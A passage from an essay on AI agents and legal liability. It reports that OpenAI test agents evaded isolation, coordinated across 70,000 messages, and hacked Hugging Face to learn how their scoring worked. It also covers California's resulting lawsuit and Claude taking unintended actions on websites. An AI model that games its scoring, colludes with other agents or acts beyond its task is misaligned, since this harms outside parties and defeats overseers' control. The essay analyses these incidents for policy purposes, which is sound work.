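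These ideas are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how the agents would behave. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* covers 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents over 23 days in early 2026. One per cent of the agents produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments. The paper also examines the software that most of the agents ran on, and concludes that an agent's posts depended mainly on the files and instructions it had just read. So an agent that proposes a court after reading about cryptocurrency and contracts may not be inclined to obey one.

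### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a few per cent took part, but many of the others may not have had the chance.

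The agents were trying to get a passing score, even though many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their results honestly. The prospect of detection therefore gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face's computers, and did not stop them from cheating.

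These agents had no property or customers to lose and could not be sued, so only respect for other people's rules could have restrained them. In 700 cases it did not, even though agents recognised that the attack went beyond their tasks. This is strong evidence against relying on today's agents to obey the law for its own sake, but we cannot infer from it whether the same agents would have held back if they had had savings or a business to protect.

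The incident is more informative about whether agents remain small, separate actors. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks thus acted almost as one for a few days. Owning property might even have made this easier, since they could have paid one another for help.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude had no property at stake there either, so the same limit applies.

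### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta accuses the company of developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and calls it a public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

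Bonta also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then obstructed his investigation. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

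The case avoids several of the difficulties described above because one rich company ran all the agents. California did not have to trace them or worry about whether the defendant could pay. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 owners in different countries, California might not have sued anyone. Even with a single, rich defendant, it filed the suit four months after an attack that lasted a few days.

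Foreseeability could still matter a great deal. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the court agrees, other developers will find it harder to avoid liability by saying that their agents surprised them. Even if OpenAI persuades the court that nobody could have predicted this attack, a developer whose agents do something similar next year will have a much weaker excuse.
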